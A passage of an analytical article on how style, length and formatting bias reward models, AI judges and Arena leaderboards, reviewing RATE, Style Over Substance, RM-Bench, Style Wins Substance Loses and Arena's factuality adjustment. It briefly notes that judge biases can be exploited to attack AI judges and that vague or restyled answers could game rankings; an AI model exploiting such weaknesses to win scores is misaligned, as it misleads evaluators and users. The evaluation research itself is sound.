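| Industrialisation | Short | 106.4 | 128.3 | 120.8 | 21.9 | 7.5 |
| Cricket | Long | 140.2 | 132.6 | 125.1 | 7.6 | −7.5 |
| Gravity | Long | 79.4 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
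| Digg (a website) | Long | 137.1 | 113.3 | 109.9 | 23.8 | −3.4 |
| Hurricanes | Long | 135.2 | 134.3 | 139.7 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Average | | | | | 18.8 | 2.0 |

For these eight answers, the naive estimate, which is the average score of the four long originals minus that of the four short ones, is 14.1. The single-rewrite estimate is about nine times RATE's, though eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length reliably. Much of the gap between those two estimates comes from the short answers, which scored 25 points more on average after GPT-4o made them longer and then short again than they had originally. Some had missing capitals and spelling mistakes, which GPT-4o corrected, and a single-rewrite estimate includes that improvement in the effect of length.

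Huang, Qiu and colleagues made reward models more accurate by subtracting everything associated with length from their scores. That result could be consistent with length itself having little effect, because longer answers may also tend to have other features that raise scores too much, such as heavy formatting. Subtracting the association with length would remove part of those features' influence too.

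Reber and colleagues also found that retraining FsfairX to produce OffsetBias reduced length bias by less than naive estimates suggest. The retraining may also have made the model penalise complexity.

### What RATE assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct estimate on average under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when lengthening an answer as when shortening it. Second, the reward must be additive, meaning the unintended changes add the same amount to it whether or not the answer has the feature. If headings help long answers more than short ones and GPT-4o adds headings to both, the effects of the headings won't fully cancel.

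The assumption about direction is doubtful for length. GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens the answer again. RATE would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length. If the facts raise the reward, this error would inflate RATE's estimates for length, so it can't explain why they came out small.

A style-normalised comparison relies on similar reasoning, because both answers pass through the same rewriter and should pick up similar traces. But RATE is less affected when the rewriter corrects an error. Its two texts come from the same original, so an error fixed in the first rewrite will normally stay fixed in the second. When a researcher compares two different answers, the rewriter usually corrects an error in only one of them, and rewriting both again would not bring the error back, so the researcher still has to check the claims.

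### Missing human votes

None of these studies asked people to choose between two different answers after a model had rewritten both into one style. In the closest study, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people compared two rewritten versions of the same answer.

In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) also kept the content fixed and varied the style. They had a language model write abstracts for machine-learning papers as 30 personas, from a sleep-deprived PhD student to Geoffrey Hinton, basing every version of a paper's abstract on the same methods and results. GPT-4o then judged which of two abstracts made stronger claims. It chose the most cautious persona's abstract over the paper's real one 14% of the time, and the most assertive persona's 94% of the time.

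Qiu and colleagues also collected 420 judgments from 42 people, but asked them which abstract made stronger claims, not which was better. The personas may differ in substance as well as presentation, since an abstract that claims a wider use for the same results asserts more.

An arena could collect the missing votes by showing normalised answers to half of its visitors in a randomised trial, like those LMSYS hoped to run. If a model won 60% of battles with its original answers and 54% with faithful rewrites, its presentation would account for six percentage points of its win rate, relative to the chosen style.

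## Setting good style against good content

Rewriting two answers in the same style removes style from the comparison. Researchers can also set style against content by giving the worse answer the better presentation.

A judge that ignores style may still be a poor judge. One that chose by tossing a coin would pick the answer with headings about half the time, so it would look unbiased in any test that changes only an answer's formatting, even though it couldn't detect mistakes. A test of a judge's quality therefore has to vary content and style independently.

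### Four versions of one answer

The simplest design uses four versions of an answer, one for each combination of correct or flawed content and plain or polished style. The previous section's two answers about cooking pasta are a plain, correct version and a polished, flawed one. To complete the set, a researcher would correct the boiling point in the polished answer and introduce the same error into the plain one.

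| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two correct answers, one polished | How much the judge likes polish |
| A correct and a flawed answer in the same style | Whether the judge notices the error |
| A polished, correct answer and a plain, flawed one | Very little, because style and content favour the same answer |
| A plain, correct answer and a polished, flawed one | Whether polish can outweigh the error |

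Suppose that being correct adds c to the log-odds that an answer wins, and polish adds s. If only the flawed answer is polished, the correct one wins with log-odds of c − s. Here is how often three imaginary judges would pick the correct answer:

| Judge | c | s | Same style | Only the correct answer polished | Only the flawed answer polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
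| Careful reader | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 92% | 82% |
| Hasty reader | 0.3 | 0.5 | 57% | 69% | 45% |

Given two correct answers, the careful reader and the hasty reader would each choose the polished one 62% of the time. A test that varied only style would therefore give them the same score and rank the coin-tosser above both.

The value of c depends on the error as well as the judge. Almost any judge would reject an answer that recommends drinking bleach but miss a date that is wrong by one year. Researchers who plant errors can therefore make the same judge look good or bad depending on which errors they choose, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

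Adding c and s also assumes that polish doesn't affect how easily a judge notices an error. If confident wording hides mistakes, c will be smaller for polished answers. A researcher with all four versions can check this by comparing how often the judge picks the correct answer when both answers are plain and when both are polished.

### Planted errors and human raters

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write six versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Each version came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One version was correct. Three contained factual errors (one minor, about three minor, or about three major). The other two had no factual errors but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Wu and Aji checked all the answers and edited those that didn't fit the intended version.

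The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

The raters were 377 American crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 experts, and two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude 1. The people Wu and Aji call experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The raters compared the answers in pairs, in both orders. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, with every version starting at 1,000.

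| Answer | Crowd: long | Crowd: short | Experts: long | Experts: short | GPT-4: long | GPT-4: short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 970 | 1,162 | 1,029 | 1,482 | 1,096 |
| One minor error | 1,074 | 1,002 | 1,137 | 964 | 1,415 | 988 |
| Several minor errors | 1,032 | 952 | 1,024 | 873 | 1,206 | 851 |
| Several major errors | 1,025 | 937 | 892 | 832 | 861 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 941 | 1,138 | 986 | 1,213 | 824 |
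| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 921 | 1,108 | 855 | 771 | 582 |

Wu and Aji conclude that raters treated factual errors more leniently than short answers or bad grammar. The crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1,025) above short, correct ones (970), and GPT-4 rated long answers with several major errors (861) above long answers with bad grammar (771). The experts did the reverse in both cases and were lenient only towards minor errors.

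The crowd and GPT-4 also went wrong for different reasons. By the Elo formula, the crowd would choose a long, correct answer over an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time, but over a short, correct one 67% of the time. The crowd therefore went wrong mostly because it hardly reacted to the errors, even when length gave the flawed answer no advantage, which means that c in the formula above was small.

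GPT-4 chose a correct answer over one with major errors 97% of the time when both were long, so it could clearly detect the errors. But presentation also strongly affected its judgments. It rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short, correct one, and Wu and Aji found that it sometimes identified an answer's errors in its written explanation and still preferred that answer.

The short answers probably gave less advice, so a reader could reasonably prefer a 100-word answer with one wrong number to a 50-word answer with no wrong numbers. Preferring the answer with the ten cups of coffee is much harder to defend.

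The expert ratings are less certain than the others. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, or about 33 for each version, so chance could easily move one of their ratings by 50 points. They rated short, correct answers 137 points higher than long ones with major errors, which is a large enough gap to take seriously. The 22-point gap between their ratings for short answers with spelling mistakes and short answers with one minor error is too small to rely on.

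### Rating each quality separately

Wu and Aji's remedy was to ask for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 received a separate request for each quality. This changed its ratings substantially:

| Answer | GPT-4: overall | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,482 | 1,200 | 1,415 |
| Correct, short | 1,096 | 1,158 | 1,199 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1,206 | 993 | 1,200 |
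| Several major errors, long | 861 | 794 | 995 |
| Spelling mistakes, long | 1,213 | 1,139 | 1,051 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 771 | 1,018 | 560 |

The rankings clearly improved when GPT-4 judged only accuracy. Short, correct answers rose above long ones with several minor errors, and answers with bad grammar rose above those with major factual errors.

The ratings of different qualities still influenced one another. The answers with grammar mistakes contained no planted factual errors, but GPT-4 rated their accuracy 182 points below that of the correct answers. It also rated the language of answers with major factual errors below that of answers with spelling mistakes. Some of this may be reasonable, since Wu and Aji's definition of language included coherence, and an error such as recommending Floga makes an answer less coherent. But GPT-4 seems to have partly based its rating of each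 quality on a general impression of the answer.

Separate ratings helped human judges much less. The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ones, which suggests that they already prioritized accuracy. In the published version of the study, Wu and Aji (2025) report no significant improvement for the crowd. Even when asked only about accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short, correct ones (955 versus 963). Separating the questions can't help a judge that doesn't notice errors, only one that notices them and gives them too little weight.

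### Assertive wording and attractive formatting

People may miss errors partly because confident wording makes an answer sound true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for comparison.

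The crowd found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. It also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers counted fewer. Assertive wording made the errors themselves harder to see, an interaction that simply adding c and s leaves out.

The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison. The researchers also annotated the answers themselves and could presumably tell which ones sounded assertive, so their annotations are an imperfect standard. A cleaner test would put the same error in two versions of one answer and change only how confidently they are worded.

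Another part of the study shows why separate ratings may not help crowd workers much. Hosking and colleagues showed some workers an answer written for a different question. The answer was irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told workers to judge the truth of its claims regardless of the question. The workers still marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. Like GPT-4, they seem to have let an overall impression affect their judgment of particular qualities.

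A different group of workers gave the overall scores, and they put little weight on factual errors. Refusing to answer lowered a score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this may partly be because better answers sounded more assertive.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and AI models overlook misinformation and prefer attractive presentation when judging answers, and whether they show gender and authority biases. Both kinds of judge were vulnerable to varying degrees, and the researchers could exploit the biases to attack AI judges.

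### RM-Bench: right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests for reward models and covers general questions, mathematics, coding and safety. It pairs a right answer with a wrong one for each of 1,327 prompts. A reward model is correct if it scores the right answer higher.

Many earlier tests took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to write both answers in most cases. For general questions, they had it insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and coding, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety prompts test whether a reward model prefers refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers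 to harmless ones, and a separate, uncensored model wrote the harmful answers.

A correct answer and a wrong one can differ by a single word. One correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement". The reward model URM scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

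Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues divide equally into three groups:

- Easy: the right answer is more detailed or more formatted.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer is more detailed or more formatted.

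The best reward model in the original test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding, where a judge that can't tell whether a proof or program works has little except presentation to go on.

### How clean the styles are

The answers in the hard comparisons differ in completeness as well as in style and correctness. Correct answers to the general questions averaged 351 tokens in the detailed plain version and 40 in the short one. The short version must leave out most of what the detailed one contained, so a judge that prefers a detailed, wrong answer to a short, correct one may be rewarding completeness as well as length.

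Even removing the Markdown seems to have changed some content. GPT-4o was told to remove only the formatting, but the correct answers to safety prompts shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols are unlikely to account for more than half of an answer's tokens.

The normal comparisons are not perfectly matched either. In the detailed answers to general questions, the wrong versions were about 16% longer than the right ones. This slightly lowers the accuracy of any reward model that scores longer answers higher, and makes it look worse at detecting errors than it is.

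Liu and colleagues also used four reward models, and the chatbots trained with them, to examine whether better scores on the test lead to better chatbots. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on general questions produced chatbots whose scores fell less under style control. Across tests of mathematics, coding and safety, the correlation between reward-model and chatbot performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from four reward models (p = 0.07).

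### Current scores

The best reward models now do far better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of them trained on 26 million preference pairs, which the developers selected using human labels and AI judges. The best model in the series scored 93.5% on hard comparisons. It was an experimental version that also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

The last two columns of the table use the formula from the start of this section, where c is the weight of correctness and s is the weight of style. Easy comparisons have log-odds of c + s and hard ones have log-odds of c − s, so half their sum estimates c and half their difference estimates s. These estimates are rough because each percentage combines several subjects and different amounts of styling.

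| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Correctness (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 2.67 | 0.81 |
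| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B, experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 3.19 | 0.52 |

Skywork's progress came mainly from getting better at recognising correct answers. Between the 2024 model and the best one from 2025, the weight of style fell by about half, while the weight of correctness more than tripled. The two ordinary V2 models with 8 billion parameters learned from the same 26 million pairs but scored 82.6% and 92.8%, so the training data can't fully explain the scores.

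SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the 20 leading reward models in the 2024 test, but only because it scored plainer answers slightly higher. When both answers had the same style, it detected fewer errors than most of the others.

Average accuracy can mislead too. A reward model that always followed style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would average 50%, the same as random guessing. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average of 50.8% for a judge that compares embeddings, but that average doesn't show whether the judge follows style or guesses at random.

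Reward models trained on ordinary preference data still favor style over content. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a widely used dataset, and it scored 42.4% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's RM-Bench results, gave more weight to pairs expected to help on hard comparisons and hurt on easy ones, and retrained the model.

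Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. By the same rough calculation, the weight of style fell from 1.13 to 0.38, and the weight of correctness from 0.82 to 0.65. The method greatly reduced the influence of style on the reward model's scores but did not improve the model's ability to detect errors. Because the researchers chose the method's weights using RM-Bench, part of the gain may be specific to that test. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

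General-purpose chatbots can serve as judges on this test, but the published comparisons are out of date. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 73.1% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. Today's leading models are much better at mathematics and coding and should detect many more of the errors, so these scores are a poor guide to how much polish would affect their judgments.

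### Five criteria and one overall verdict

*RM-Bench* measures how often style and correctness decide a verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) instead asked AI judges to rate the qualities behind their verdicts. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question test, a judge compared each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4 and said which answer was better overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness.

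The researchers then compared each model's scores on the five criteria with its overall score. The figures are average correlations across four judges (two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges implicitly gave style the most weight. But a correlation of 0.999 could also mean that the judges treated "style" as another word for overall quality. If a judge picks an answer first and then gives it the higher style score, its style and overall scores will match perfectly even if correctness drove the choice. Wu and Aji's GPT-4 ratings show that an overall impression can affect such ratings.

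The researchers' other experiment is stronger because it changed the answers. They took the highest-scoring model's answers and damaged them in four ways. They changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
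| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm clearly affected the judge's verdicts more than the factual errors did, but it ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one claim in a usually long response. The original answers came from a model with 8 billion parameters and probably contained errors already, so one more may not have changed many verdicts. A fairer comparison would test one sarcastic sentence against one false sentence, or vary the number of each.

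The researchers also didn't combine the changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pleasant tone would make up for a wrong answer. It does show that a developer could gain far more on this test by adjusting the tone and length of a model's answers than by removing one error from each.

Training results show a similar pattern. Feuer and colleagues compared models before and after DPO, using Arena-Hard-Auto and 19 existing tests with known answers. In the clearest case, DPO raised a model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The gain reflected more than style, since safety rose by 5.0 points and instruction-following by 1.9. But the AI judge's score alone would not have revealed the loss of knowledge.

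### Enriched, hollow and flawed research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) crossed style with content in proposals for scientific research. Some automated research systems generate far more ideas than anyone could test and use an AI judge to choose among them. If the judge prefers grand language, researchers may spend money on the wrong experiments.

The study took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 turned each into a set of 15 versions, which included the original. Some changed only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Four others varied the substance or served as a reference:

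- Plain: the idea without rhetorical packaging.
- Enriched: the idea with more substantive information.
- Hollow: the persuasive language without the detail that supported it.
- Flawed: the idea with weaknesses added to its logic.

Mixed versions combined the two kinds of change, for example by describing a flawed idea with great confidence. The AI judge scored every version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

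Ji and colleagues calculated three measures from these scores. The Style Bias Index measures how much a change of style moves the score. For a styled version, it is the average of

|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

where each word stands for that version's score. The plain score cancels, which leaves the average absolute difference between the styled version and an ordinary paraphrase. A judge that ignores style should have an index near zero.

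Because the index uses an absolute value, random variation also raises it. Suppose style doesn't affect a judge's scores, but its scores for any text vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point. The average absolute difference between two scores would then be about 0.56. Ji and colleagues' four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566, so the index alone doesn't establish that they consistently favored any style.

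The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the better idea scores higher, across three comparisons: enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate covers the hard comparison in the four-version design, and is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language. Both measures count a tie as a failure, so a judge that scored at random and sometimes gave equal scores would get less than 50%.

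These are the results for judges that received only the idea, without related papers to consult:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 16% | 61% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 45% | 72% |

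The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, was more than twice as sensitive to style as the 27B version but much better at picking the stronger idea. Choosing a judge by style sensitivity alone would have meant wrongly choosing the 27B version. The larger model may have given more tied scores, which would lower all three of its figures.

OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers, is an even clearer example. When it also received a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, its Style Bias Index fell to 0.078, which is close to perfect. But its other two scores were zero, apparently because it gave nearly every idea the same score, regardless of style or substance.

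The paper's standard errors for these results are far too small. For a share p, they equal p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance for 100 comparisons, and the standard error is the square root of that. For Qwen3.5-4B's 86%, it would be about 3.5 percentage points instead of the 0.1 in the paper.

The title also overstates the results. Across the four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background reading, strong ideas in plain language beat weak ones in persuasive language 55.4% of the time, even with ties counted as losses. The judges recognised better substance in 50.4% of the other pairs. If persuasive language generally helped weak ideas win, the first figure should be the lower one. The two sets contain different kinds of pairs, which could explain the gap, but most of these judges seem to have had more trouble recognising substance at all than looking past style. The exception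 is Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores varied a lot with style and which almost never preferred the stronger idea.

Telling the judges to watch out for style barely helped, raising substance recognition from 50.4% to 55.1%. Ji and colleagues got much better results by training a small model to generate a description of each idea's style and a warning about it for the judge. Substance recognition rose to 75.9% and the Adversarial Win Rate to 89.9%, while the Style Bias Index fell only to 0.501. The small model may also have learned to recognise the hollow and flawed versions that DeepSeek-V3 had written, in which case its descriptions could have shown the judge which ideas were weak.

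### From research ideas to ordinary answers

The percentages from this study probably don't carry over to ordinary chatbot answers. A research proposal is supposed to persuade, and nobody knows whether the idea will work until someone tries it. But many ordinary answers contain claims that a judge can check or may already know to be false. The hollow ideas also resemble vague answers more than wrong ones, so the results are a better guide to requests for advice or analysis than to factual questions.

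Another difference is that these judges marked each idea on five scales, whereas a judge in a battle sees two answers and picks one. Marks on a scale can easily tie, which lowers two of the three measures. In a direct comparison, the judge might notice that one idea explains its method and the other doesn't.

Some of the measured style bias was justified, because clarity was one of the five qualities and a wordier or grander text may really be less clear. Clarity also moved the most, by an average of 1.185 points. If that average covers the same judges and settings as the overall index of 0.566, clarity accounts for about 42% of the index, and the other four qualities average 0.41.

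Nor did the rewrites always preserve the substance. When people checked 320 pairs, they found that 93.1% kept it intact.

The design would work as well for ordinary answers. *RM-Bench* already uses most of this design, but its short versions lose too much content to isolate style. A better test would make the same claims in every version, apart from planted errors of several sizes, and have people and current AI models judge the same pairs. It would report ties separately to distinguish judges that couldn't tell two answers apart from those that preferred the wrong one.

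## Arena's factuality adjustment: measuring accuracy instead of subtracting style

Planted-error experiments found that ordinary readers often miss mistakes, so a wrong answer that looks good can win votes. Style control addresses this indirectly by subtracting the advantage associated with length and formatting. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality adjustment, which checks the claims in a sample of battles and blends the results into the ranking. The setting is optional on the text and search leaderboards, and Arena's changelog lists no change to that through 26 October.

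### From claims to a winner

Arena picks battles at random and extracts the individual claims from both answers. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. A claim about the president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance or a detail invented for a story doesn't.

A system of search agents, AI models that look things up on the web, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of verified claims, so that about 90% of the claims rated 0.9 should be true. It averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the gap between the two averages into a result:

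y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

Here p_A and p_B are the averages for answers A and B, and y is the share of a win that A receives. T determines how much a given gap between p_A and p_B counts.

Of the two earlier answers about cooking pasta in the mountains, the plain one makes four true claims. The formatted one makes three claims, one of them false, that water boils at a higher temperature there. If the agents give every true claim 0.95 and the false one 0.05, the plain answer averages 0.95 and the formatted one 0.65. With T at 0.05, the plain answer receives 0.998 of a win, and the emoji and "Great question!" don't affect that result.

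Arena doesn't publish T, but it chooses T so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Human votes count as 1, 0.5 or 0, so most factuality results must also be close to 0 or 1. If a third of votes are ties and the gaps in accuracy follow a bell curve, a gap of half a standard deviation would count as about 0.9, where 1 is a full win. Bigger margins do count as stronger wins, as Arena says, but fairly small margins already count as nearly full wins.

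Some answers contain nothing to check, and Arena has separate rules for them.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, but the human vote still counts |

An answer without checkable claims can therefore never lose on factuality. Suppose a model never makes such claims, and when its opponents do, their claims are false overall in 10% of battles. The model wins those 10% and ties the other 90%, for a score of 55%. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize this, which should work for outright refusals. At the default weight of 25%, the five points above 50% add 1.25 points to the combined score, and losing about 1.7 points of the human vote would cancel that gain.

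Vagueness might be a better strategy. If the plain pasta answer left out the figure of 90 °C at 3,000 metres, it would have one fewer claim that could be wrong, and few voters would notice the omission.

### Combining accuracy with votes

The usual Bradley-Terry model finds the strengths that make the human votes most probable. Arena's composite model instead finds one set of strengths that fits the votes and the factuality results together, by minimising

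L = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty

Each L measures how badly the strengths predict one kind of result, and w is the weight on factuality, 0.25 by default. The penalty discourages extreme strengths. For one battle with result y, where the strengths give A a chance q of winning, the loss is

−(y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q))

This works for fractional wins as well as whole ones. Each of the two losses presumably has to be averaged over its battles, since otherwise millions of votes would outweigh a much smaller number of factuality results.

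With two models and no penalty, the loss is lowest when q equals the weighted average of the human-vote and factuality results. If A wins 60% of the human votes but averages 30% on factuality, the combined share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%. A's lead falls from about 70 points to about 17.

| A's share of the human vote | A's factuality result | Combined share | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
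| 60% | 60% | 60% | 70 |
| 60% | 50% | 57.5% | 53 |
| 60% | 30% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 0 |

A factuality result of 30% reflects A's accuracy relative to B's, not the share of A's claims that are true. A could be right 85% of the time and still get 30% because B is usually a little more accurate. With more than two models, each model's strength has to fit its results against many opponents, so the combined score is only roughly a weighted average.

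Arena expects the default weight to keep inaccurate models off the top of the leaderboard, which seems realistic when the leaders are so close. In November 2026, the first-place model led the tenth by 26 points. By the two-model calculation, a factuality result of 39% against the tenth-place model would have erased that lead.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why the weight isn't higher. The checking is "very pedantic", and ranking on factuality alone would put a nearly empty answer that was entirely true above a detailed, helpful one that was 90% true. Few people would want that unless the stakes were extremely high.

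### Which models rose and fell

By the July launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Answers averaged about five claims in text battles and nearly ten in search battles. The checkers judged 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims to be true. Accuracy was highest in mathematics and lowest in legal and government questions, though the differences between fields were small.

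Arena recalculated every model's score at weights from 0% to 100% and found patterns by developer.

| Developer | Change in score as the weight rises | Accuracy of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up or flat | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Up or flat | Much worse with Grok 4.1, then recovering |
| Anthropic | Down or flat | Roughly level; Opus 4.5 was the most accurate Opus until 4.8 |
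| Google | Down or flat | Roughly level; the Gemini 2.5 models are still the most accurate |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement on the first Muse Spark, but still behind |

Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 also fell sharply, and most open models fell to some extent. These results are all from July, and Arena has since added newer flagships to the text leaderboard, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the table doesn't reliably show which developer is most accurate now.

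A falling score doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate. In the two-model example, A lost a quarter of its lead even with a factuality result of 50%, because its votes were better than average but its accuracy was no better than average. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight rose, as one would expect if popularity and accuracy are nearly unrelated. The help page is therefore wrong to say that models that drop significantly must be much less factual than their peers. Arena's direct comparison is better evidence. In that comparison, OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate, while voters generally preferred Anthropic's.

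Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference and factuality scores, and it argues that factuality therefore needs to be measured separately. The weak correlation supports this argument only if Arena's checkers measure accuracy well, because random factuality scores would also correlate weakly with preference scores.

### Whether style needs correcting at all

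Arena argues that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do". Clear prose and sensible formatting help people understand an answer, so a chatbot that writes well deserves some credit. The more serious worry is that a stylish answer will hide errors. Style control uses length and formatting as a rough proxy for that problem, whereas the factuality setting measures the errors.

This is a convincing argument against using style control to improve accuracy. In the French votes, there was no sign that correcting for style brought a ranking closer to the results of capability tests. Correcting for style can also remove quality, as LMArena acknowledged.

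However, the case for correcting style also holds when answers contain no errors. LMSYS introduced style control so that a model's strength would reflect the model instead of the length of its answers. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes answers a standard deviation longer, which added about 43 points in the 2024 votes. They would tie on a factuality check. The composite model would reduce the advantage from longer answers to about 32 points, as it would reduce any advantage in votes that wasn't matched by accuracy. If voters were wrong to reward the extra length, three quarters of the resulting error would remain in the score.

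Developers can also change formatting far more easily than they can improve accuracy, so if a leaderboard rewards both, they will tend to add formatting first, as the Llama 4 episode suggests. In about a quarter of text battles, neither answer contains a checkable claim. If someone asks for a cover letter, for example, presentation may still sway the vote, and the factuality setting cannot correct for it.

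Whether style deserves credit depends on how someone will use the model. A person reading instructions on a phone benefits from a numbered list, but a company that feeds the model's output into another program doesn't benefit from bold type and would want a ranking that ignored it.

Adding style terms to the human-vote part of the composite model could combine the two corrections, but Arena's published formula has no such terms. By default, Arena's text leaderboard still corrects for style and leaves the factuality adjustment off, which seems inconsistent with the argument that measuring errors is the better approach.

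A drawback of measuring errors separately is that the composite model can penalise the same error twice. Some voters notice a false claim and vote against it, and the factuality result then counts the error again.

### How reliable the checkers are

Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information. But the tower has been 330 meters tall since 2022, when it got a new antenna. Many older pages still give 324, and an automatic checker that found one could make the same mistake.

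Arena reports no error rate for its checkers, but says that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. *DeepFact* (2026) offers some support for that claim. When its AI checker disagreed with a dataset's human labels, experts reviewed 30 of the disputed claims without knowing which verdict was the checker's, and agreed with the checker on 28. But the experts could use AI tools, and reviewing only disagreements can't reveal errors that the checker and the original labels share.

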